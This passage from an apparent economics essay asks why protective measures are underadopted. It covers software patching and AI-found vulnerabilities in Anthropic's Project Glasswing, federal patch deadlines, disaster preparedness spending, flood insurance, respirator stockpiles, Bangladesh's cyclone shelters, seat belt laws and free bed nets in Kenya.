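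Larger companies cited disruption to operations (48 percent) and competing revenue priorities (46 percent) as barriers, while smaller ones cited the difficulty of testing patches (59 percent). "At least sometimes" is an easy threshold to meet, especially for a large company, which has far more systems in which to make an exception. Still, these answers suggest that many organisations know about the flaw and decide to wait.

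Waiting can be sensible. Installing a patch may mean taking a system offline, and a patch can break other software that depends on it, so careful organisations test it first. Most flaws also turn out not to matter much, since attackers use fewer than 4 percent of known flaws, according to a CISA estimate cited by Edwards. Simple rules for choosing what to patch can select more flaws than most organisations could keep up with. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found that one such rule would select more than 130,000, or 70 percent of all those published.

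Suppose a patch costs a company $2,000 in staff time and lost service, and an unpatched flaw costs it an average of $20,000 if attackers are using it. If attackers use 4 percent of flaws and the company can't tell which, a patch saves $800 on average and isn't worth installing. Once the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a flaw as known to be exploited, the expected saving rises to $20,000 and the company should patch. On these figures, the company does better to leave most flaws unpatched and fix the ones CISA lists.

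The answer changes if the break-in also hurts outsiders, such as customers whose data the attacker steals. If these outsiders lose another $40,000, patching an unlisted flaw saves society an average of $2,400. Leaving it unpatched is then underadoption, because part of the benefit of patching goes to others, which is also why firms free-ride on each other's security.

Low patching rates for ordinary flaws are therefore weak evidence of underadoption, while low rates for KEVs are much stronger evidence. Even some KEVs can wait, depending on the system they affect. In SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*, CISA contrasts a flaw in a public web server that gives access to customer accounts with the same flaw in an internal system that holds the cafeteria menu.

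The Qualys data point to a shortage of capacity. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025, and the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. If they had simply come to care less, they would probably have closed fewer flaws or taken longer over each one. They also patched 63.7 million instances before CISA added the flaws to its KEV list, 30 percent more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched this early fell from 16.6 percent to 12.1 percent.

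But capacity is partly a choice, because a company that can't double its security team overnight can still decide to hire over a year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A company that names revenue priorities as a barrier has probably decided not to do the same. That decision may be right for its shareholders, who don't bear all the losses from a break-in.

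### Deadlines and automatic updates

In November 2021, CISA's binding directive *BOD 22-01* created the KEV list and required US federal agencies to fix the flaws on it by set dates. An earlier directive already gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones (CISA slides, 2022). Deadlines for KEVs varied, but from early 2022 most were three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

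Even so, CISA reported in 2023 that the number of KEVs left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the directive doesn't bind. If federal agencies would have managed the same 31 percent without the directive, it accounts for the other 41 percentage points.

That estimate could be too high or too low. Federal agencies may have started with more long-neglected flaws that were easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of the order. The comparison also leaves out any help that the public list gave to other organisations, which would understate the effect. CISA was also assessing its own programme. But Edwards found a similar pattern in Bitsight's scans, which don't depend on what agencies report. Federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than other organisations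 to fix KEVs by CISA's deadlines.

On average, organisations fixed only 40 percent of KEVs in time. If organisations not bound by the directive fixed about the same share, federal agencies fixed about 65 percent in time, and roughly a third of their fixes still came late. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* also finds faster repairs in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications, and tentatively attributes them to regulation.

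Deadlines don't make patches easier to install, so their effect suggests that patching depends on motivation as well as capacity. Agencies may have met the deadlines partly by moving staff from other work, including fixing other flaws. That would still be an improvement if the other flaws were less dangerous.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a new directive that ranks flaws by whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is a KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. The time limits are 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to the Taiwanese news site iThome (陳, 2026). A KEV on a system open to the internet must be fixed within 3 days, weekends included, if attackers can automate the attack or take complete control. Agencies may put off low-risk flaws, which frees capacity to meet the shorter deadlines.

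Some private companies will also have to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, when FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, makes them compulsory (FedRAMP, 2026).

CISA already sets short deadlines for patching. In late October 2026, it found that hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP and gave federal agencies only days to install the patches (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026). It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026), so nobody can yet say how much harm the deadline prevented.

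Automatic updates remove the need for users to decide whether to patch. A browser that installs its own patches protects even users who do nothing. This helps most when people neglect patches because they forget or can't be bothered. It suits software that can restart in seconds better than a hospital system or a payment server, where an unexpected restart could do serious damage. One faulty update can also reach every machine at once.

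The patching studies provide little evidence of how much difference automatic updates make. Edwards notes that Bitsight's scans almost never detect programs on users' own computers, such as browsers, which are the most likely to update themselves. The long median patching times from Bitsight and Moody's therefore mainly describe servers and network equipment, where somebody usually has to choose when to patch. Software in general is probably patched faster than these medians suggest.

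### When AI finds the flaws

AI offers a test of what happens when one stage of protection, finding flaws, suddenly becomes much easier. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, using its models. Its public dashboard gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

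| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

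Maintainers had patched 629 flaws, which is 12 percent of those reported to them and less than 2 percent of all the candidates. The patches protect only people who have installed them, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

Most of the drop happens before a maintainer hears about the flaw. At least 28,000 candidates had neither been through outside review nor gone straight to a maintainer. Anthropic says human review is what limits the pace, because the security firms have to reproduce each flaw and write a report. The firms have also confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet passed on to maintainers.

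Maintainers are short of time too. Many are volunteers, and other people were already sending them large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two schemes that paid people to report flaws to this excess demand. One of them was run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. At that rate, a project with the average number would need about 15 weeks to fix them one at a time.

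By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the number was low partly because many reports were still within the 90-day window and some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The 90-day window should have mattered less by November, but the patched share was still only 12 percent, compared with 14 percent in May. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the May figure covers only serious flaws and new reports keep arriving. Even so, there is no sign yet that patches are catching up with reports.

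This problem differs from a company ignoring a known exploited vulnerability (KEV). Here, companies have no patch to install because patches aren't being produced fast enough. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and the people who check and repair the code now have the backlog.

### Can the dashboard be trusted?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic withholds details of open flaws because publishing them would help attackers. This is true, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check most of the claims.

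VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). About five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws but the ledger showed only 202. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap.

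Garrity also found that Claude tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

His doubts about whether the findings are real are harder to assess. He questions Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of reviewed findings are valid because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 are only 9 percent of the ledger's 2,736 findings, most of which were still waiting for an outcome, and Anthropic can withdraw a finding much faster than a maintainer can write a patch.

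Some of the unpatched flaws may also not need a patch. Anthropic counts any real flaw as valid, even one that someone has already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because attackers couldn't normally reach it. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of flaws patched is a better guide to the project's value, but that number lags behind because patches take time.

Companies that check their own code have patched flaws much faster. In May 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, and within three weeks its business customers had used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview.

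Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership. A company fixing its own code doesn't have to report the flaw to a stranger and wait for a volunteer to fix it. It also has paid staff and suffers if an attacker gets in, whereas an open-source maintainer may earn nothing from a fix that protects thousands of companies. The comparison is loose because there are no figures for how many flaws the companies found or how serious they were, and companies may have started with the easy ones. But it fits the theory that people provide more protection when they benefit from it and control the fix. It also suggests that paying maintainers, or lending them engineers, would do more for open-source software than finding another 10,000 flaws.

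### The rush to patch

The surge in reported flaws now extends well beyond Anthropic's projects. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of flaws disclosed publicly in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly release, a record at the time. Greig reports that Google counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

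Attacks have risen too, but they involve a tiny share of these flaws. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. An organisation that tried to patch everything at top speed would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks. But it is hard to know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, especially as AI helps them turn a new patch into a working attack. Checking more software before release, for instance with machine-checked proofs, would leave fewer flaws to patch later.

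Hurried patching has its own dangers. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Press reports linked them to the rush to patch, but the link is unconfirmed. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge in patches has peaked, but Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, has warned that the worst is a few months away and that there won't be time to patch critical infrastructure.

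A company should test a patch for as long as testing reduces the risk of an outage more than the delay adds to the risk of a break-in. Suppose an outage and a break-in would cost the company the same amount, and a week of testing cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The company should wait if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 1.5 percent, and install the patch at once if it is higher. For most flaws the chance is far lower, so a week's delay is good practice. For a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) on a public server, it may well be higher, and the company should accept the greater risk of an outage that comes with patching at once.

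## Do governments and households prepare for disasters as much as it pays to?

Attackers may exploit an unpatched flaw within days, but a levee can be built decades before it has to hold back a serious flood. The US federal government has spent rather little on preparing for disasters. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to US property and crops. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, or 6 cents for every dollar of relief, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009).

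Healy and Malhotra concluded that this was far too little and that voters were partly responsible. The amount alone doesn't prove it was too little, since some defences cost more than the damage they prevent.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes for nearly all US counties. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. When a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, its damage in the current cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Relief spending had no significant effect on later damage.

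Nationally, 1 percent more preparedness would have cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage in one election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra also counted savings in later cycles. They reduced the figure by about a third for each cycle to allow for 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year. The savings per dollar are then $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

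This estimate is very imprecise, with a statistical margin of error that alone runs from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would make preparedness a good investment. Preparedness money may also go to places that have just had a disaster, where damage would probably have fallen anyway. When Healy and Malhotra allowed for earlier damage, the estimated effect fell by about a fifth.

The conversion from percentages to dollars is also questionable. Healy and Malhotra applied the 0.105 percent to all the damage in the country, but only 35 percent of their county records showed any preparedness spending, and the rest had nothing to raise by 1 percent. If half the damage happened in counties with no such spending, the saving would be closer to $7.50 than $15.

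The National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered, also found large savings using a different method. The table shows national averages from its *Mitigation Saves* (2020).

| Measure | Cost | Savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current building codes instead of those of about 1990 | $1.2 billion per year of new building | $13 billion | 11 |
| Federal grants since 1995 | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6 |
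| New buildings that exceed the codes | $4 billion per year of new building | $16 billion | 4 |
| Private retrofits of existing buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4 |

To calculate a benefit-cost ratio, analysts add up the losses a measure is expected to prevent over the life of the building, giving less weight to later savings, and divide by the cost. Suppose it costs $10,000 to raise a house above a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would do $100,000 of damage. The expected saving is $1,000 a year. Over 50 years, those savings are worth $13,800 today at an interest rate of 7 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.4. At 3 percent, they are worth $25,700 and the ratio is 2.6. The US government's standard rate is 7 percent, and the Institute lists as an open question whether that rate makes economic and ethical sense.

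Some of the ratios also depend heavily on the value of preventing deaths and injuries. Federal grants for protection against wind cost $13.6 billion and produced $70 billion of benefits, but $62 billion of that came from preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The other $8 billion wouldn't have covered the cost. Flood rules in building codes save about five times their cost in property alone. The ratio for wildfire retrofits is uncertain because they could cost anywhere from $53 billion to $240 billion. It is about 8 at the lowest cost and 2 at the highest.

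The study's funders had an interest in the results. They included the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards many of the grants, and the International Code Council, which publishes the codes. However, 24 independent experts reviewed the work, according to the Institute's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019).

### The next dollar

A high average ratio of benefits to costs doesn't show that spending more would save money. For example, raising a house might cost $2,000 a foot. The first foot might prevent $12,000 of expected damage, the second $6,000, the third $3,000 and the fourth $1,500. Raising the house four feet would then prevent $22,500 of expected damage for $8,000, a ratio of 2.8, but the fourth foot would cost $500 more than it saves.

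Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that if the government does the most urgent projects first, the best remaining project will save less than $15 per dollar. They calculate that spending another dollar per person, or $291 million in total, would leave the country about $4 billion better off, but only if the extra money saved as much per dollar as the earlier money. If it saved a fifth as much, the gain would be about $600 million.

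For new buildings, the Institute recommended exceeding the codes only as long as each further step saved at least as much as it cost. Along rivers, for example, it found it worthwhile to raise some new buildings up to 5 feet above the expected flood level, instead of the 1 foot that codes require. The average ratio of benefits to costs for doing so is about 5, but going higher still would add more in costs than in savings. This is good evidence of underadoption where builders stop at 1 foot.

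ENR's *Federal Grant Hazard Mitigation Benefit-Cost Ratio Is 6:1* (2018) notes that tenants gain the most when buildings exceed the codes, while developers bear the extra cost. This gives developers a reason to build only to code. They could charge more for safer buildings, but, as with secure software, customers may not be able to tell the difference.

### Votes for relief

Politicians may have even less reason to spend on preparedness than developers do. Healy and Malhotra found that when relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

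Federal spending moved in line with these rewards. Spending on relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The 2004 preparedness figure would be $3.55 if it included firefighting grants, most of which were a response to terrorism.

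But voters may have been rewarding money paid to individuals, rather than disaster relief in general. Presidents won votes for relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes either. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward a president who paid them to strengthen their own roofs.

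Healy and Malhotra tested several other explanations. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main problem. They also didn't reward larger projects or respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test whether voters had heard about the projects, because they had no measure of news coverage.

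Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters do want prevention but seldom hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. They also described to respondents hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing relief spending.

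Favouring prevention in a survey is easy because nobody has to pay the taxes, and the respondents weren't a random sample. But voters have also supported it in real referendums. Among those that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022, Gilens and colleagues found 11 that dealt only with disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 percent of these, compared with 75 percent of the whole group. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the approval rate below 75 percent, and supporters may have chosen times when people remembered a recent disaster. Still, the results show that voters don't always reject prevention that costs money.

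The two studies are compatible if voters reward preparedness only when they know about it. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, but few people notice when a county improves its drainage. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative reports in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

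If lack of publicity is the problem, a president could gain votes by making preparedness visible. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

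### Households without flood insurance

Voters who neglect levees may not know about them, but homeowners decide for themselves whether to insure. Only 17 percent of homeowners in the area that Hurricane Harvey devastated in 2017 had flood insurance (Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues, 2023, *Insuring against catastrophic risks*).

High prices don't fully explain why many homeowners lack flood insurance. The economist Katherine Wagner studied 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states between 2001 and 2017, as Healthcare Economist's *Why don't people buy natural disaster insurance?* (2025) describes. She found that fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk flood zones had flood insurance, although premiums were about two-thirds of the expected cost of their claims.

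One explanation is that people ignore a risk altogether if it seems unlikely enough. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses* found in laboratory experiments that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because people can least afford large losses.

Kunreuther and Pauly's *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) shows that even a rational buyer may ignore small risks if it takes effort to learn how large they are. Suppose an insurance policy would leave a homeowner $50 a year better off, but finding that out would take $200 worth of time. A homeowner who expects to move within three years would do better not to look into it. If an insurer or regulator supplied a reliable estimate, people who had ignored the risk might buy insurance.

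A short time horizon can have the same effect. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 22 percent chance of happening at least once in 25 years (1 − 0.99^25). People are much more likely to insure or protect themselves when they see the 25-year figure, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Insurance the most misunderstood industry*. In Contant's *Why your clients will buy insurance only after a disaster*, the economist Howard Kunreuther says that people who look only a year or two ahead see no payback from an expensive home improvement.

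Expected aid could also discourage people from insuring. Federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. Much of that went to farmers and local governments, so a flooded household couldn't count on recovering 59 percent of its losses. Aid can also only discourage people who expect it, which excludes those who never think about floods.

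Refusing insurance is sometimes reasonable. In an example from the National Academies, someone with an expected loss of $10 would pay another $2 to avoid the uncertainty, so they should buy a policy at $11 and refuse it at $15. Earthquake policies with large deductibles can be worth less to the owner than they cost. A policy that costs $1,500 a year and pays out an average of $500 is a poor deal for most people who could survive the loss without it.

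Low insurance take-up is also weaker evidence of underadoption than a failure to raise houses, because insurance pays for flood damage but doesn't prevent it. When premiums cover only two-thirds of expected claims, somebody else has to cover the rest, so part of a new customer's gain is other people's loss. Society benefits because insurance spreads losses that would ruin a single household, but that benefit is much smaller than the total payout. Insurance reduces damage mainly if it gives owners a reason to strengthen their homes. Kunreuther (2016), in *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, favours premiums based on risk, but adds that insurers and regulators are prone to short-term thinking too.

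### A stockpile of respirators

In 2006, three years before a flu pandemic, the US government bought 104 million N95 respirators for its Strategic National Stockpile because it was worried about pandemic flu. These face masks filter out most airborne particles.

| Date | N95 respirators in the national stockpile |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Government buys 104 million |
| 2009 | Stockpile sends out 85 million |
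| Early 2020 | About 12 million left |
| April 2020 | Nearly none left |
| November 2020 | 142 million |

The stockpile worked in 2009, but the government never fully replaced what it had used. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that the respirators had been bought with emergency funding and that manufacturers were calling for new purchases by mid-2009. The manufacturers stood to profit, but they were right about the danger. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* says that the stockpile held 12 million respirators at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and that neither the Obama nor the Trump administration had restocked it.

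Sources differ on the counts. CBS News, in *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year*, puts the number released in 2009 at more than 98 million. It also reports that the health secretary told the Senate in February 2020 that the stockpile held 30 million masks and the country would need at least 300 million. The 30 million may include simpler kinds of mask. By any of these counts, the country had a small fraction of what it needed.

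Officials didn't restock masks because the stockpile's budget was about $600 million a year and they gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). That makes sense in an ordinary emergency, because hospitals can buy masks from their usual suppliers but may have no other source of a rare drug. This approach doesn't work in a pandemic, when hospitals everywhere order masks at once.

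The government could probably have afforded to restock. At a dollar each, 85 million respirators would have cost about 14 percent of one year's budget, or less than 2 percent a year if spread over a decade. But even a full stock of 100 million, the original target, would have met at most a third of the need, and former managers say they never meant the stockpile to supply the entire country for months.

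By April 2020, the stockpile was nearly out of respirators, masks and gowns (Biesecker, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*, 2020). By late November, it held 142 million respirators (Wyoming Public Media, 2020). The government bought more than it had in 2006, but only after the disaster had begun.

A large one-off purchase of masks may repeat the problem if nobody pays to maintain the stock. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a fixed stock is a poor way to prepare and proposes a rotating one, which would send masks out for use and replace them with new ones. Manufacturers would then have steady orders between pandemics and could raise production more easily in an emergency.

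### Promises after COVID

By September 2026, many world leaders seemed to have little interest in preparing for another pandemic, according to Cullinan's *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (2026). They have been more willing to sign agreements. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Countries are still negotiating an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed by studying them, and now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

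In October 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan (2026), *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). Its July draft, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), called the world "still insufficiently prepared".

Funding for pandemic preparedness is modest. In February 2026, the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Fletcher, 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). Six months earlier, the US health department had begun winding down mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly as much. Private companies may not fill such a gap, because they can earn less from a vaccine than from a drug.

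Whether $500 million is too little depends on what it achieves. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the $500 million would pay for itself if it reduced one year's expected loss by half a percent. That seems like a small reduction, but nobody knows whether these 20 projects will achieve it.

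At a conference in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as national defence instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies would benefit from a larger budget. But if preparedness were in the defence budget, it might not have to compete each year with hospitals, which always have patients who need the money now.

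### When the memory fades

New Orleans's flood defences, like the respirators, are an example of spending that surges after a disaster and then lapses. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the defences and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called them the top concern. The questions weren't identical, and some people may have worried less because repairs were under way, but the drop is very large.

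Katrina also changed minds in California. Experts had called the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Katrina. In 2006, 64 percent of its voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Many of them lived in Los Angeles, which most of the work wouldn't protect.

Most disasters don't have this effect. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending didn't rise significantly in counties that had suffered more damage, although relief spending did. Neglect therefore seems to be normal except after an exceptionally vivid disaster. Such a disaster can also lead to too much protection, and they suggest airline security after September 11, 2001 as a possible example.

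The evidence that governments and households spend too little is strongest for flood and earthquake protection in new buildings, because analysts have compared the costs and savings of each added level of protection. The evidence is weaker for pandemics, because nobody has good figures for how much additional spending would help, and for insurance, because some people are right not to buy it. Some of the low spending is sensible, but that can't explain why residents of a city below sea level stopped worrying about levees within two years.

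### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has kept up its preparations for half a century. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. Cyclone Sidr, a comparably powerful storm, killed fewer than 5,000 in 2007. When Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the authorities moved more than 2 million people to safety and fewer than 50 died. These storms differed in track, tide and strength at landfall, so preparation doesn't explain the entire fall in deaths. But the population had more than doubled since 1970, which without preparation would have put more people in danger.

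Bangladesh's government and the Red Crescent set up a volunteer cyclone warning network in the early 1970s. The death toll from the 1991 cyclone showed that warnings weren't enough when people had nowhere safe to go, and the country then built many more shelters. Several things probably helped the effort last. Cyclones come often enough for volunteers to practise and for villagers to see the warnings work. The network is also cheap to run because it relies on tens of thousands of unpaid volunteers. And many of the shelters serve as schools, so villages have a reason to maintain them even in years without a storm.

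## What made some protective technologies spread?

Bangladesh's cyclone shelters lasted partly because they were also schools. Other protective technologies spread because someone changed a law, a price or a default setting. Seat belts, bed nets, web encryption, substitutes for CFCs and post-quantum encryption all went from little use to wide use, and there is some evidence of why each one did.

### Seat belts

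The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about 11 percent of drivers wore them. Owners had already paid for the belts, which took seconds to fasten and mainly protected the wearer, so neither price nor a lack of personal benefit can explain such low use.

Carmakers had long thought that safety was bad for sales. Ford advertised optional seat belts on its 1956 models, and when Chevrolet outsold it that year, many in the industry blamed the safety advertising, although styling and engines may have mattered more. In 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca went to the White House to complain to President Nixon about safety rules, including a plan to require airbags.

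Two early attempts to get people to wear seat belts failed. Leon Robertson and colleagues published a controlled study in 1974 that used cable television to show belt advertisements to some households in a town and not to others. After nine months, drivers in the two groups wore belts equally often. In the same year, the government made carmakers fit a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within months.

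Laws requiring people to wear seat belts increased their use. New York's law, the first in the country to cover adults, took effect at the end of 1984. National use rose from 14 percent that year to 42 percent in 1987, 71 percent in 2000 and 90 percent in 2016.

Carmakers helped to pass state laws requiring people to wear seat belts, mainly because they still didn't want to fit airbags. In 1984, the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered them to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by 1989. The industry then paid for a campaign to pass them. Most states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the carmakers had to fit airbags or automatic belts anyway.

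Laws probably raised seat belt use more than changing attitudes did. In Britain, use rose faster than attitudes usually change. About 40 percent of British drivers wore belts before wearing them became compulsory in January 1983, and more than 90 percent did within weeks.

Stricter enforcement also increased seat belt use. Some US states let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) compared states before and after they passed laws, and found that the stricter kind raised use by about 22 percentage points and the weaker kind by about 11. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults, and roughly a quarter of people there don't wear one, compared with less than a tenth nationally.

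Fines for not wearing a seat belt are tiny compared with the danger. A driver who never buckles up, makes 1,000 trips a year and gets a $50 ticket every two years would pay an average of 2.5 cents a trip. This small penalty persuaded people who had ignored the risk of death, perhaps because drivers can easily imagine getting a ticket this week. The law may also have changed what people thought was normal.

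### Free bed nets

A bed net treated with insecticide protects the person sleeping under it from malaria and helps the neighbours by killing mosquitoes. In the early 2000s, many aid organisations sold nets cheaply instead of giving them away. They reasoned that people who paid for a net would value it and use it, and that charging would keep nets from going to people who didn't need them.

In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas (2010) randomly assigned Kenyan antenatal clinics to give pregnant women free antimalarial bed nets or to sell the nets at one of several low prices. Raising the price from zero to 60 cents, a tenth of what a net cost, cut the share of women who took one by 60 percentage points.

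Women who paid for a net were no more likely to use it than women who got one free. When the researchers visited homes some weeks later, they found about 60 percent of the nets hanging, at every price. Charging also didn't direct nets to the women who needed them more. Anaemia is a common sign of malaria, and the women who paid were no more anaemic than the average patient.

In a second random draw, some women who had agreed to pay for a net received a surprise discount, so women who were equally willing to buy paid different amounts. This separated the effect of paying from the effect of being willing to pay. Paying more didn't make women use the net more.

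The cost per life saved is less certain. The table shows simplified results for 100 women, assuming a net costs $6 to supply.

| | Free | 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Women who take a net | 100 | 40 |
| Nets in use | 60 | 24 |
| Cost to the programme | $600 | $216 |
| Cost per net in use | $10 | $9 |

Selling the nets costs slightly less per net in use, so free nets cost less per life saved only if each net in use saves at least 11 percent more lives when 60 women use nets than when 24 do. That is plausible, because widespread use kills more of the mosquitoes that bite everybody. Cohen and Dupas concluded that free distribution would probably cost less per life saved and would certainly save many more lives. But their experiment didn't measure the community benefit, so they had to take its size from other research.

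Free nets also spread quickly outside the experiment. Abdisalan Noor and colleagues (2007) surveyed young children in four rural Kenyan districts over two years. About 7 percent slept under a treated net when most nets came from shops. That rose to 24 percent after clinics began selling heavily subsidised nets, and to 67 percent after a mass giveaway in 2006, before the experiment. The surveys had no comparison group, but the jump after the giveaway is much too large to be a continuation of the earlier trend, and the experiment provides evidence that price was the cause.

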